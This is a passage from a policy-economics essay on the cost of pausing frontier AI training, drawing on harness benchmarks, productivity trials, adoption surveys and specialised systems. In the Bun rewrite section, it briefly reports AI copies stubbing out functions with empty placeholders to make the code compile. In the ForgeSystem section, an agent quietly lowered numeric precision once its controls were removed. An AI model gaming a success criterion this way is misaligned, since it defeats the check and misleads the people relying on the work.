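OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

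Most of the value behind Astra's extra 37 points was already in use. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product, so customers of those products already had the better memory. The Standard harness leaves it out because ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models on equal terms, as it told The Decoder after OpenAI published the Sol result. Those who could still gain are developers who build on the model without these settings.

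The result is even less informative about economic value. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a lot of paid work consists of finding out what the client wants. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, found Astra about 80 rating points worse than Sol on a benchmark weighted towards economically valuable tasks. Yet under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol scored 7.8%.

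### Other comparisons of harnesses

In other tests, changing the harness moved scores by anywhere from less than 1 percentage point to nearly 50. Much of that variation is probably due to how bad the weaker harness was. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so we can't tell from the gaps which features mattered.

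In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison and registered his predictions in advance. He tested five models with three harnesses on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points on the harder questions when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. The simplest harness also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to save money, so the results are less representative of how people use these systems.

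A larger test found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave 642 programming tasks to three open-weight models, each with three harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks with every harness, so a better harness could not have helped them much.

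The harness had a bigger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another. A business that already gets acceptable answers might value halving the cost more than gaining a few extra points.

Small comparisons are easy to overinterpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper, changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test had only 15 customer-service tasks, and noise from running each task once was about 0.13. Averages can also hide useful differences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a harness may change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. A hospital could still get more value from the model with such a harness, because it only needs one that works on its own records, even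 if it is no better on average.

### Whether better use narrows the gap between models

The argument for restraint holds only if making better use of existing models makes the next model less valuable. In these experiments, that would mean a good harness helps the weaker model more than the stronger one.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of programming tasks, depending on the harness. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. Even with the best harness, GPT-4o scored far below them. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in the same harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a bigger gain than GPT-4o got from any change of harness.

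Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their harness but found no such pattern. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models he tested, gained the most from the more structured harnesses. A company with a structured harness would therefore have more reason to want the stronger model, which makes structured harnesses and stronger models complements.

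ARC-AGI-3 is an example of the opposite. NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 in AVO, a harness with lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck. The system completed all 25 public games with a score of 100%, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 30% for Opus 5 alone. Astra led Opus 5 by more than 30 points with minimal harnesses, but the lead disappeared with elaborate ones. NVIDIA warns that its run differed from ARC Prize's in too many ways to measure what AVO contributed, and anyone can study the public games beforehand. Still, the disappearance of the lead is what the function with a ceiling in the previous section would predict. Outside a benchmark, though, people whose problems are solved tend to bring harder ones.

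### Randomised trials with people

Unlike benchmark scores, randomised trials include the work a person has to do to explain the task, check the answer and fix what went wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, run by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

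Those models are now several generations old. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval: 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up, and that the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment lost developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. In its February 2026 progress report, METR adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so time spent on each task is no longer a good measure of their output.

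Nobody can tell how much of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster came from people learning to get more out of AI, because the models also improved between the trials and the mix of tasks changed.

A biology trial reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 found no benefit from AI on its primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance. The trial followed 153 novices working in a laboratory, some of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% reached the endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of roughly one person if the groups were about equal in size. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result is also weak evidence about newer models.

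Both trials compared having AI with not having it. Measuring how much more value people can get from an existing model requires comparing ordinary and skilled use of that model. A direct test would give everyone the same model and randomly assign some of them training, a better harness or a reorganised job. Studies of firms come closer to this comparison but usually lack random assignment.

### How much is left to find

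Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's abilities *elicitation*, and they disagree about how much of it remains to be done.

On one view, nobody can put a confident upper limit on how useful today's models would become during a pause in training. For example, no experiment has ruled out that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the computing power used to train the best current models, could get them to automate 95% of present AI research tasks, though many people who worry about AI would call this false. Testing it would take years of work on one model, and developers drop each model within months because a better one arrives. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, may be the last that researchers explored thoroughly; thousands of them spent years on it. Models that reason at length before answering only became public in late 2024, and other discoveries of that size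 may remain.

The reply, from a discussion when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, is that the gains from better elicitation can be roughly bounded. Companies now train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at practice tasks and should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks of that kind. Its performance there can then serve as a generous estimate of what better elicitation could achieve on messier work, where success is hard to check automatically. On this view, using vastly more computation per answer might give users the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but the price would make this somewhat impractical.

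This limit has become much looser since then. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a limit based on well-practised programming tasks now allows near-perfect performance on messy work of similar length. The limit also assumes that nobody finds a new elicitation method. That assumption seems reasonable for a forecast of the next few months, but it is much weaker for a pause of several years, because a pause would give thousands of people a reason to keep working on the same model.

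This somewhat strengthens the argument for restraint, because in the formal models the cost of waiting fell most when restraint freed labour for work that would not have happened otherwise. Long-term elicitation is a good example of such work, since few companies will spend three years improving their use of a model they expect to replace in four months.

### A frozen model can become more dangerous

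But better elicitation also improves abilities that a pause is meant to contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on its own cyberattack tests when the harness used compaction. An assistant that follows a patient's case over several months would need the same feature, so a rule against harnesses that help attackers would also forbid much of what makes a model useful in a hospital.

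AVO shows how the work could feed back into AI development. Before NVIDIA tried it on puzzle games, the system spent seven days rewriting a small program that carries out a central calculation in modern AI models. It explored more than 500 approaches, and the result ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a widely used program for the same job. Such speedups make AI cheaper to train and run. The pause aimed only at AI research would presumably forbid this use, but inspectors would have to catch people misusing a harness they could legally own for other purposes.

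Capability can therefore keep rising under a limit on training. A model that was sub-frontier on the day of a freeze could, a few years later, outperform every system that existed that day. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a wide range of people could enhance a frontier model after its release. Safety tests don't remove this problem. OpenAI advises evaluators to report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget, so a government that froze training because current models had passed their tests would be relying on lower bounds.

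Governments could require new tests whenever harnesses improve, and companies could cap how much computation a customer can use for suspicious work. Both measures depend on a company keeping control of the model. In Guthmann's scenario, where the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power could ignore both measures.

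## Surveys and workplace records of unused AI value

Anyone with a bank card can buy access to most current AI models, so the number of people and firms that barely use them gives a rough first indication of the deployment gap.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a share of 22% by July. Part of the growth since early 2025 comes from a change in the question's wording. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now covers "any business function". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* notes that the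 measured rate nearly doubled to 18% when the wording changed.

A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of extra questions in the same survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year had 32% of all employees. But 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure with two much higher ones. TechInformed reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right. If one accountant uses a chatbot, a survey of workers counts that accountant as a user, and an executive might say that the firm has adopted AI, but the person who fills in the Census form may not know about it.

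Hours saved are closer to a measure of value. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming asked people who had used generative AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The savings came to 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier, or about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. These figures rely on respondents' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

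The same data allow a crude estimate of one part of the gap. In late 2025 the savings were 2.0% of all hours and about 41% of workers were users, so the average user saved roughly 5%. If every worker saved that much, the total would rise from 2% to 5%. That could be too high, because many non-users have jobs such as driving lorries or waiting tables, where AI probably saves less time. It could also be too low, because it assumes that current users have nothing more to gain, when they probably do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. For less than 3% of tasks, at least half of workers use it, according to their column for the St. Louis Fed (2026).

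Firms' own accounts are similar. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on earnings. The sample is large (1,719 people in 97 countries), but the answers are respondents' impressions of their own employers. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds figures by business function, with 12% of respondents scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

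### A company that doubled its pull requests

Surveys can't measure how much a firm would gain by using AI more heavily. The best evidence comes from software, where programmers leave a record of nearly everything they do. One such record is the *pull request*, a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before the changes go into the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

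That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave multipliers of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the true gain could still be much smaller than the headline figure.

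Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and in the month-by-month estimates it did not double until the ninth month. This was close to a best case, since the company set no limit on AI spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856, and the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

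Checking the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, as their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

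Human review is also becoming less common in public AI research code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the review rates of pull requests with and without traces of AI, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor.

### From code to software that people use

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier and never adopted it. Using all the AI tools in the study raised commits (the small units in which programmers save their work) by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by only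 30%.

Their explanation is that each stage of production needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Let $G_s$ be the factor by which AI raises output at stage $s$. With the values that best fit autocomplete, a tool that only helps people type code, their model becomes

$$G_s^{-3} = 0.75\,G_{s-1}^{-3} + 0.25$$

The exponent comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human work such as review and testing. If AI supplied unlimited code but helped with nothing else, the first term would vanish and output at the next stage would rise by a factor of $0.25^{-1/3}$, or 1.59. The last column of the table repeats this calculation up to the final release. The other two columns are estimates by Demirer and colleagues.

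| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Unlimited code, no other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | unlimited |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +59% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

If the model is right, autocomplete had already provided about all the benefit possible from a tool that only writes code. The agents did better, presumably because they also helped with later stages. But the 20% figure for releases is less reliable than it looks. Among the three products with separate estimates, releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code and hardly at all for users of GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex.

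The benefits of AI are even harder to trace in app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not increase. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have no attention to spare for them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. If attention is the limit, neither wider deployment nor a better model would add much. The data also leave out software that firms build for themselves, where a lot of the benefit could be.

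### Slow firms or unreliable models

One of two common explanations for why so much value goes unused is that organisations change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, emphasises this explanation. It compares AI with electricity, which did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned whole factories around it. On this account, today's firms lack access to their own data, jobs designed around AI, and people to check its work. They would benefit more from time to make these changes than from a better model, so a pause at the frontier would do them little harm.

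The other explanation is that firms hold back because present models make too many mistakes, so the gap reflects demand for better ones. An example from Narayanan and Kapoor also fits this explanation. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that refuses such a tool isn't being slow to adopt AI, and the benefit it forgoes isn't part of the deployment gap if no existing system could have delivered it.

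Some of the survey evidence favours the first explanation. Bick and colleagues find that people who do similar work use AI for very different numbers of tasks, and that measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half the variation between workers. These workers can all buy the same models, so unreliability can't explain all of the variation. The Census figures also favour the first explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which many programmers considered a large advance, but the share of firms using AI barely changed that spring. Existing users may have responded much more strongly, though, and a yes-or-no question can't measure that.

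Evidence from programmers better supports the second explanation. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output declined and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such increase. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came more from better models than from learning.

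This seems to contradict He and colleagues, who found that output grew with accumulated use, but their data can't resolve the disagreement because new models arrived while the company's developers were using AI more and more. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The autocomplete comparison also counts less against the first explanation than it appears to, because accepting a suggested line of code takes little learning and no company reorganises itself around the feature. Results from seven months with such a simple tool are weak evidence about what would happen over several years with a capable agent.

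Old code is another ambiguous case. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older codebases may have lacked the tests and documentation that an AI system needs, which people could add, or the models may have been unable to handle old code.

The two explanations are hardest to separate for review. A firm with too few reviewers has an organisational problem, but it would need fewer of them if the AI's output were more reliable. Demirer and colleagues model the review needed per unit of AI output as depending on the AI's quality.

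### An experiment that could tell them apart

The most useful evidence would come from firms that keep the same model while others upgrade. If their gains keep growing for years, they mainly needed time, but if the gains level off within months and jump only when a new model arrives, they mainly needed a better model. He and colleagues similarly recommend comparing firms, or staggering the introduction of tools, to separate the effects of accumulated use from those of model capability.

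A randomised version would give some firms the old model and others the new one. Half of each group would also get help with integration, such as connecting data, redesigning jobs and training reviewers. Let $V$ be the benefit to a firm, with the first subscript for the model and the second for whether the firm got help. The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta = (V_{\text{new, help}} - V_{\text{new, none}}) - (V_{\text{old, help}} - V_{\text{old, none}})$$

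This is a testable form of the substitutes condition from the formal models, which says that help with integration lowers the cost of restraint only if $\Delta$ is negative. Under the first explanation, $\Delta$ could be positive or negative. Firms might gain far more from integration than from a better model, but integration might still make them want the better model more than before.

None of the studies discussed here measures $\Delta$. Better models probably explain a good part of the recent gains in software, but in most other work the slowness of organisations seems to be the larger obstacle. The second judgement is less certain because it rests mainly on surveys.

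### Whether AI can do the integration work

If missing integration is the problem, AI might be able to do the integration work. The most impressive example so far is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose rules prevent many memory errors. The work took 11 days under his supervision. He thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year, and he would not have attempted the rewrite if it had required that.

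Jarred Sumner has an interest in the result. He created Bun, Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and employs him, and his report is excellent advertising for Anthropic's products. But Willison (2026), an outside software developer, inspected Claude Code on his own computer in July and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside it. So the new version is in wide use, although that doesn't verify Sumner's account of how much human work it took.

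Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others saw only the result and looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The translated program initially failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves and worked through.

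Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, some copies ran commands that interfered with the work of others. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He mostly fixed such problems by changing the instructions and rerunning the process.

This is evidence that AI can do a big, tedious technical job that people had ruled out as too expensive. But the conditions were unusually good. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the same test suite, with a million checks, worked for both. The man in charge had written the original and could decide to adopt the replacement. A hospital that wants to fit AI into its wards has no old program to copy and no ready-made tests.

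The rewrite is also relevant to demand for better models. Sumner started the project to find out whether Anthropic's new model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 that was then at the frontier, could do it. He reports no comparison with an older model, so his account doesn't show whether one would have succeeded. At the time, the project was an example of a new model creating a use that had not seemed practical before. But Anthropic has since released the model, so a freeze at today's level would leave this ability available for many other neglected jobs.

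Getting more value from existing AI would cost money. The company in the study by He and colleagues paid heavily for its gains, and FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs are limiting AI use at several of the companies McKinsey surveyed. Most of the surveyed companies still plan to spend more on AI. A training freeze might lower the price of AI labour, since chips that no longer train frontier models could run existing ones.

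## Track records of specialised AI systems

The Bun rewrite went well partly because it had an exact target and a test that was easy to run. Many specialised AI systems have the same advantages, and they can improve a great deal in one field without becoming more capable in others. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a plan for AI restraint that centres on them.

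*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). Aguirre proposes that governments ban systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and enforce the ban by capping the computing power developers may use. He classes all other systems as Tool AI.

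In a chapter called *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but narrow, and a small language model is general but not very capable. He would also allow systems that combine two of these properties (capability, autonomy and generality), under stricter management because they are more dangerous, and general systems that match but don't exceed human level. Developers could combine components into larger systems if no component came close to AGI and people could follow what the whole system was doing. Where a system acts alone, he wants a justified numerical estimate of the probability that it will leave its permitted limits. He hopes that mathematical proofs can supply this, though at present they work only for short programs and simple properties.

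Aguirre thinks the world "may lose surprisingly little" under this plan. In his view, medicine's human researchers need powerful tools more than artificial replacements. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but adds that people who wait can still build AGI later, while a disaster would be permanent. That is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help those who die in the meantime. He doesn't estimate how much longer the cures would take.

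The plan also dates from March 2025, and Aguirre calls Tool AI "probably" manageable only while it stays comparable to the leading systems of that time. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun were general, very capable and fairly independent. A strict reading of his rule might exclude them, in which case keeping to Tool AI would mean giving up some of the value people already get from existing models.

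### Protein structures

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Shape largely determines what a protein does, and determining it by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind trained the system on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public archive, together with large collections of related sequences. In a blind competition in 2020, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next-best method.

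*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) treats AlphaFold as the archetype of a successful specialised system and credits its gains to training and design aimed at a single task. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug-like molecules. Researchers now use it to check the output of other tools. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026), for example, used it to validate newly designed proteins.

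Predicting a protein's structure is still an early step towards a treatment. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, structure prediction can support a drug programme when chemists also test the molecules in the laboratory and the target protein mostly keeps one shape that a drug can bind to. DeepMind could build AlphaFold because thousands of laboratories had already done the experiments that supplied its training data, and few other fields have such an archive.

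### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the strongest case for specialised AI, because forecasters benefit as soon as they start using the system. The older method solves physical equations for the whole atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere develops into the next.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into daily operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts with slight variations that show the range of likely weather. It again reported gains of up to 20%, though the ensemble runs at lower resolution than the physics-based model.

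An "up to" figure describes only the best results. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports better scores for the AI ensemble than for the physics ensemble on temperature near the ground at every forecast range, and on rainfall in the first half of the forecast. The physics ensemble was more accurate for wind speed at 10 metres, which matters a lot to wind farm operators.

Both systems keep changing. ECMWF launched a second version of the AI ensemble on 12 May 2026 and has extended it to waves and more conditions on land. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* describes the physics system's November 2024 upgrade as the largest single improvement in ensemble scores for the upper air since 2011. A fair measure of what AI adds therefore has to compare it with the latest physics model, not the one that existed when the AI model first appeared.

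The AI models also depend on the physics system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models mostly learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and start each forecast from the physics system's estimate of current conditions. A weather service that shut down its physics system to save energy would lose that starting point.

ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the US national weather agency's AI ensemble is about as accurate as its physics ensemble and uses 9% as much computing power. A combined ensemble, with 31 forecasts from each, beats both on most measures.

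None of this required a frontier language model, so a freeze on general models would not stop it. But the forecasts would improve just as much without a freeze, so they reduce the cost of restraint only if a stronger general model would otherwise have delivered the same improvement.

### A drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine, which is developing it, used one AI system to analyse data on gene activity and pick out a target, TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring. It then designed the drug with a second AI system, which generated molecules to block TNIK, as the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes.

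*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the discovery paper, reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development. The company behind the drug calls this faster and cheaper than usual, but nobody ran the older method on the same problem for comparison.

The clinical evidence is promising but thin. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial in China with 71 patients in four groups, all of whom could keep taking their usual medicines. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A real increase would be notable because the approved drugs listed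 in *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* only slow the decline. But each group had about 18 people, so chance could explain a good part of the difference.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a larger, 52-week trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that 320 patients in 47 Chinese centres are planned for the trial. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well, in 2029 or 2030. By February 2023, the drug already had special status with the US regulator as a treatment for a rare disease. Testing and approval will therefore take at least six years after that date, compared with 18 months for the work that AI sped up.

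A pause could delay better drugs even though, as Bostrom points out, trials are slow whatever designs the drug. If a stronger model would have designed a better drug two years earlier, patients wait two more years for it, however long the trial takes. The loss is smaller when good candidates are already waiting for funding, hospitals and volunteers, because one more candidate would only lengthen the queue. A stronger model might also choose targets that fail less often, which would free trial places for other drugs. Specialised systems can also try to do this, and Insilico already uses one to predict trial results.

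### When a specialist pays for itself

Few fields have a weather service's budget or a drug company's expected profits, so the reach of specialised AI depends on what it costs. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeSystem*, state the condition for building a specialised tool:

$$B > C$$

Here $B$ is the total extra benefit over the period of use, compared with whatever would otherwise do the job. $C$ is the cost of building, checking and maintaining the tool over the same period. If the extra benefit is $b$ a year, building and checking cost $K$, and maintenance costs $m$ a year, the tool pays for itself after

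$$T = \frac{K}{b - m}$$

years, provided that $b$ is larger than $m$. Suppose a hospital group spends $300,000 on a specialised system that saves $200,000 a year and costs $50,000 a year to maintain. It breaks even after two years. But if a new general model does the job equally well after one year, the extra benefit disappears and the hospital has lost $150,000.

A hospital that expects general models to overtake a specialised system may never order it. A freeze on general models would remove that risk and make specialised systems with long payback periods worth building. These extra systems would exist only because of the restraint, which is the most favourable case in the formal models. However, a freeze would not protect a specialised system from better specialised systems. ECMWF replaced its first AI forecasting system within 15 months and has stopped running experimental weather models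 such as Aurora and FourCastNet.

AI labour can shorten the payback period by lowering $K$. ForgeSystem uses AI agents to write software for one specific purpose, such as running a particular language model on a particular chip. One part proposes and builds candidates, and another tests them. The table gives its results and those of Bespoke OLAP, a similar system by another team that builds databases for a fixed set of queries.

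| What the agents built | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software for training AI models | Standard training frameworks | 1.05 to 1.33 times as efficient |
| Programs that generate a model's output | SGLang, a widely used general program | 1.21 times as fast in isolation, 1.11 times in service |
| Small routines for AI chips | Libraries written by experts | 1.02 times as fast on average |
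| Databases for known queries | DuckDB, a general database | 11 and 45 times as fast on two query sets |

The gain depends on how many compromises there are in the existing tool's design. Experts had already tuned the chip routines for their purpose, so the agents found almost nothing to add. A general database has to handle any query, so a specialised one can drop whatever its known queries don't need.

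The agents' work cost a median of $177 for the programs that generate a model's output. A program that runs 1.11 times as fast needs about 10% less time for the same output. Assuming a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the savings on one busy chip would cover that cost in about a month. Few companies would have paid an expert to write such a program for a single model they might replace within the year.

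The effort of checking is harder to reduce. When He, Zhu and colleagues removed the system's controls in one test, the agent switched part of the training process to less precise arithmetic, which can speed up training but may make the trained model worse. In another test, they kept the controls but left out the explicit standard for training quality. The agent then required exact agreement with the original software and used only 37% of the chip's theoretical capacity, compared with 46% when it had the standard. The agents could exploit a good definition of success but needed people to supply it.

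El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that narrow systems are easier to check. Their example is SHA-256, a small program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, experts have studied it thoroughly for decades, and most modern software relies on it. A narrow component also needs fewer permissions, so an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. They note Adam Smith's point that market size limits specialisation, which here means a tool with few users may never repay its cost.

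Checking a medicine mostly means running trials. If design made up a tenth of a drug's total cost, free AI labour would cut that total by at most 10%. AI labour therefore helps most with specialised software that has cheap automatic tests, and much less with treatments.

ForgeSystem's best-documented products, like AVO's, speed up AI development. Nobody has yet shown equally cheap results for a scientific model that needs laboratory data.

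### A frontier-sized budget for biology

The proposal for a pause aimed only at AI research includes the bold estimate that spending a current frontier model's computing power and data budget on biology alone would yield a 10- to 100-fold gain in biology-specific capabilities. This estimate is based on the view that skills transfer poorly between fields, so most of what a general model learns does little for biology.

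No experiment supports the figure, and it isn't clear what would rise by a factor of 10. One possible reading is about effort. If biology now receives between 1% and 10% of the training effort, giving it everything would raise its share by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect on results could be much smaller. Early studies of language models found that prediction error $L$ falls with computing power $X$ roughly as

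$$L \propto X^{-0.05}$$

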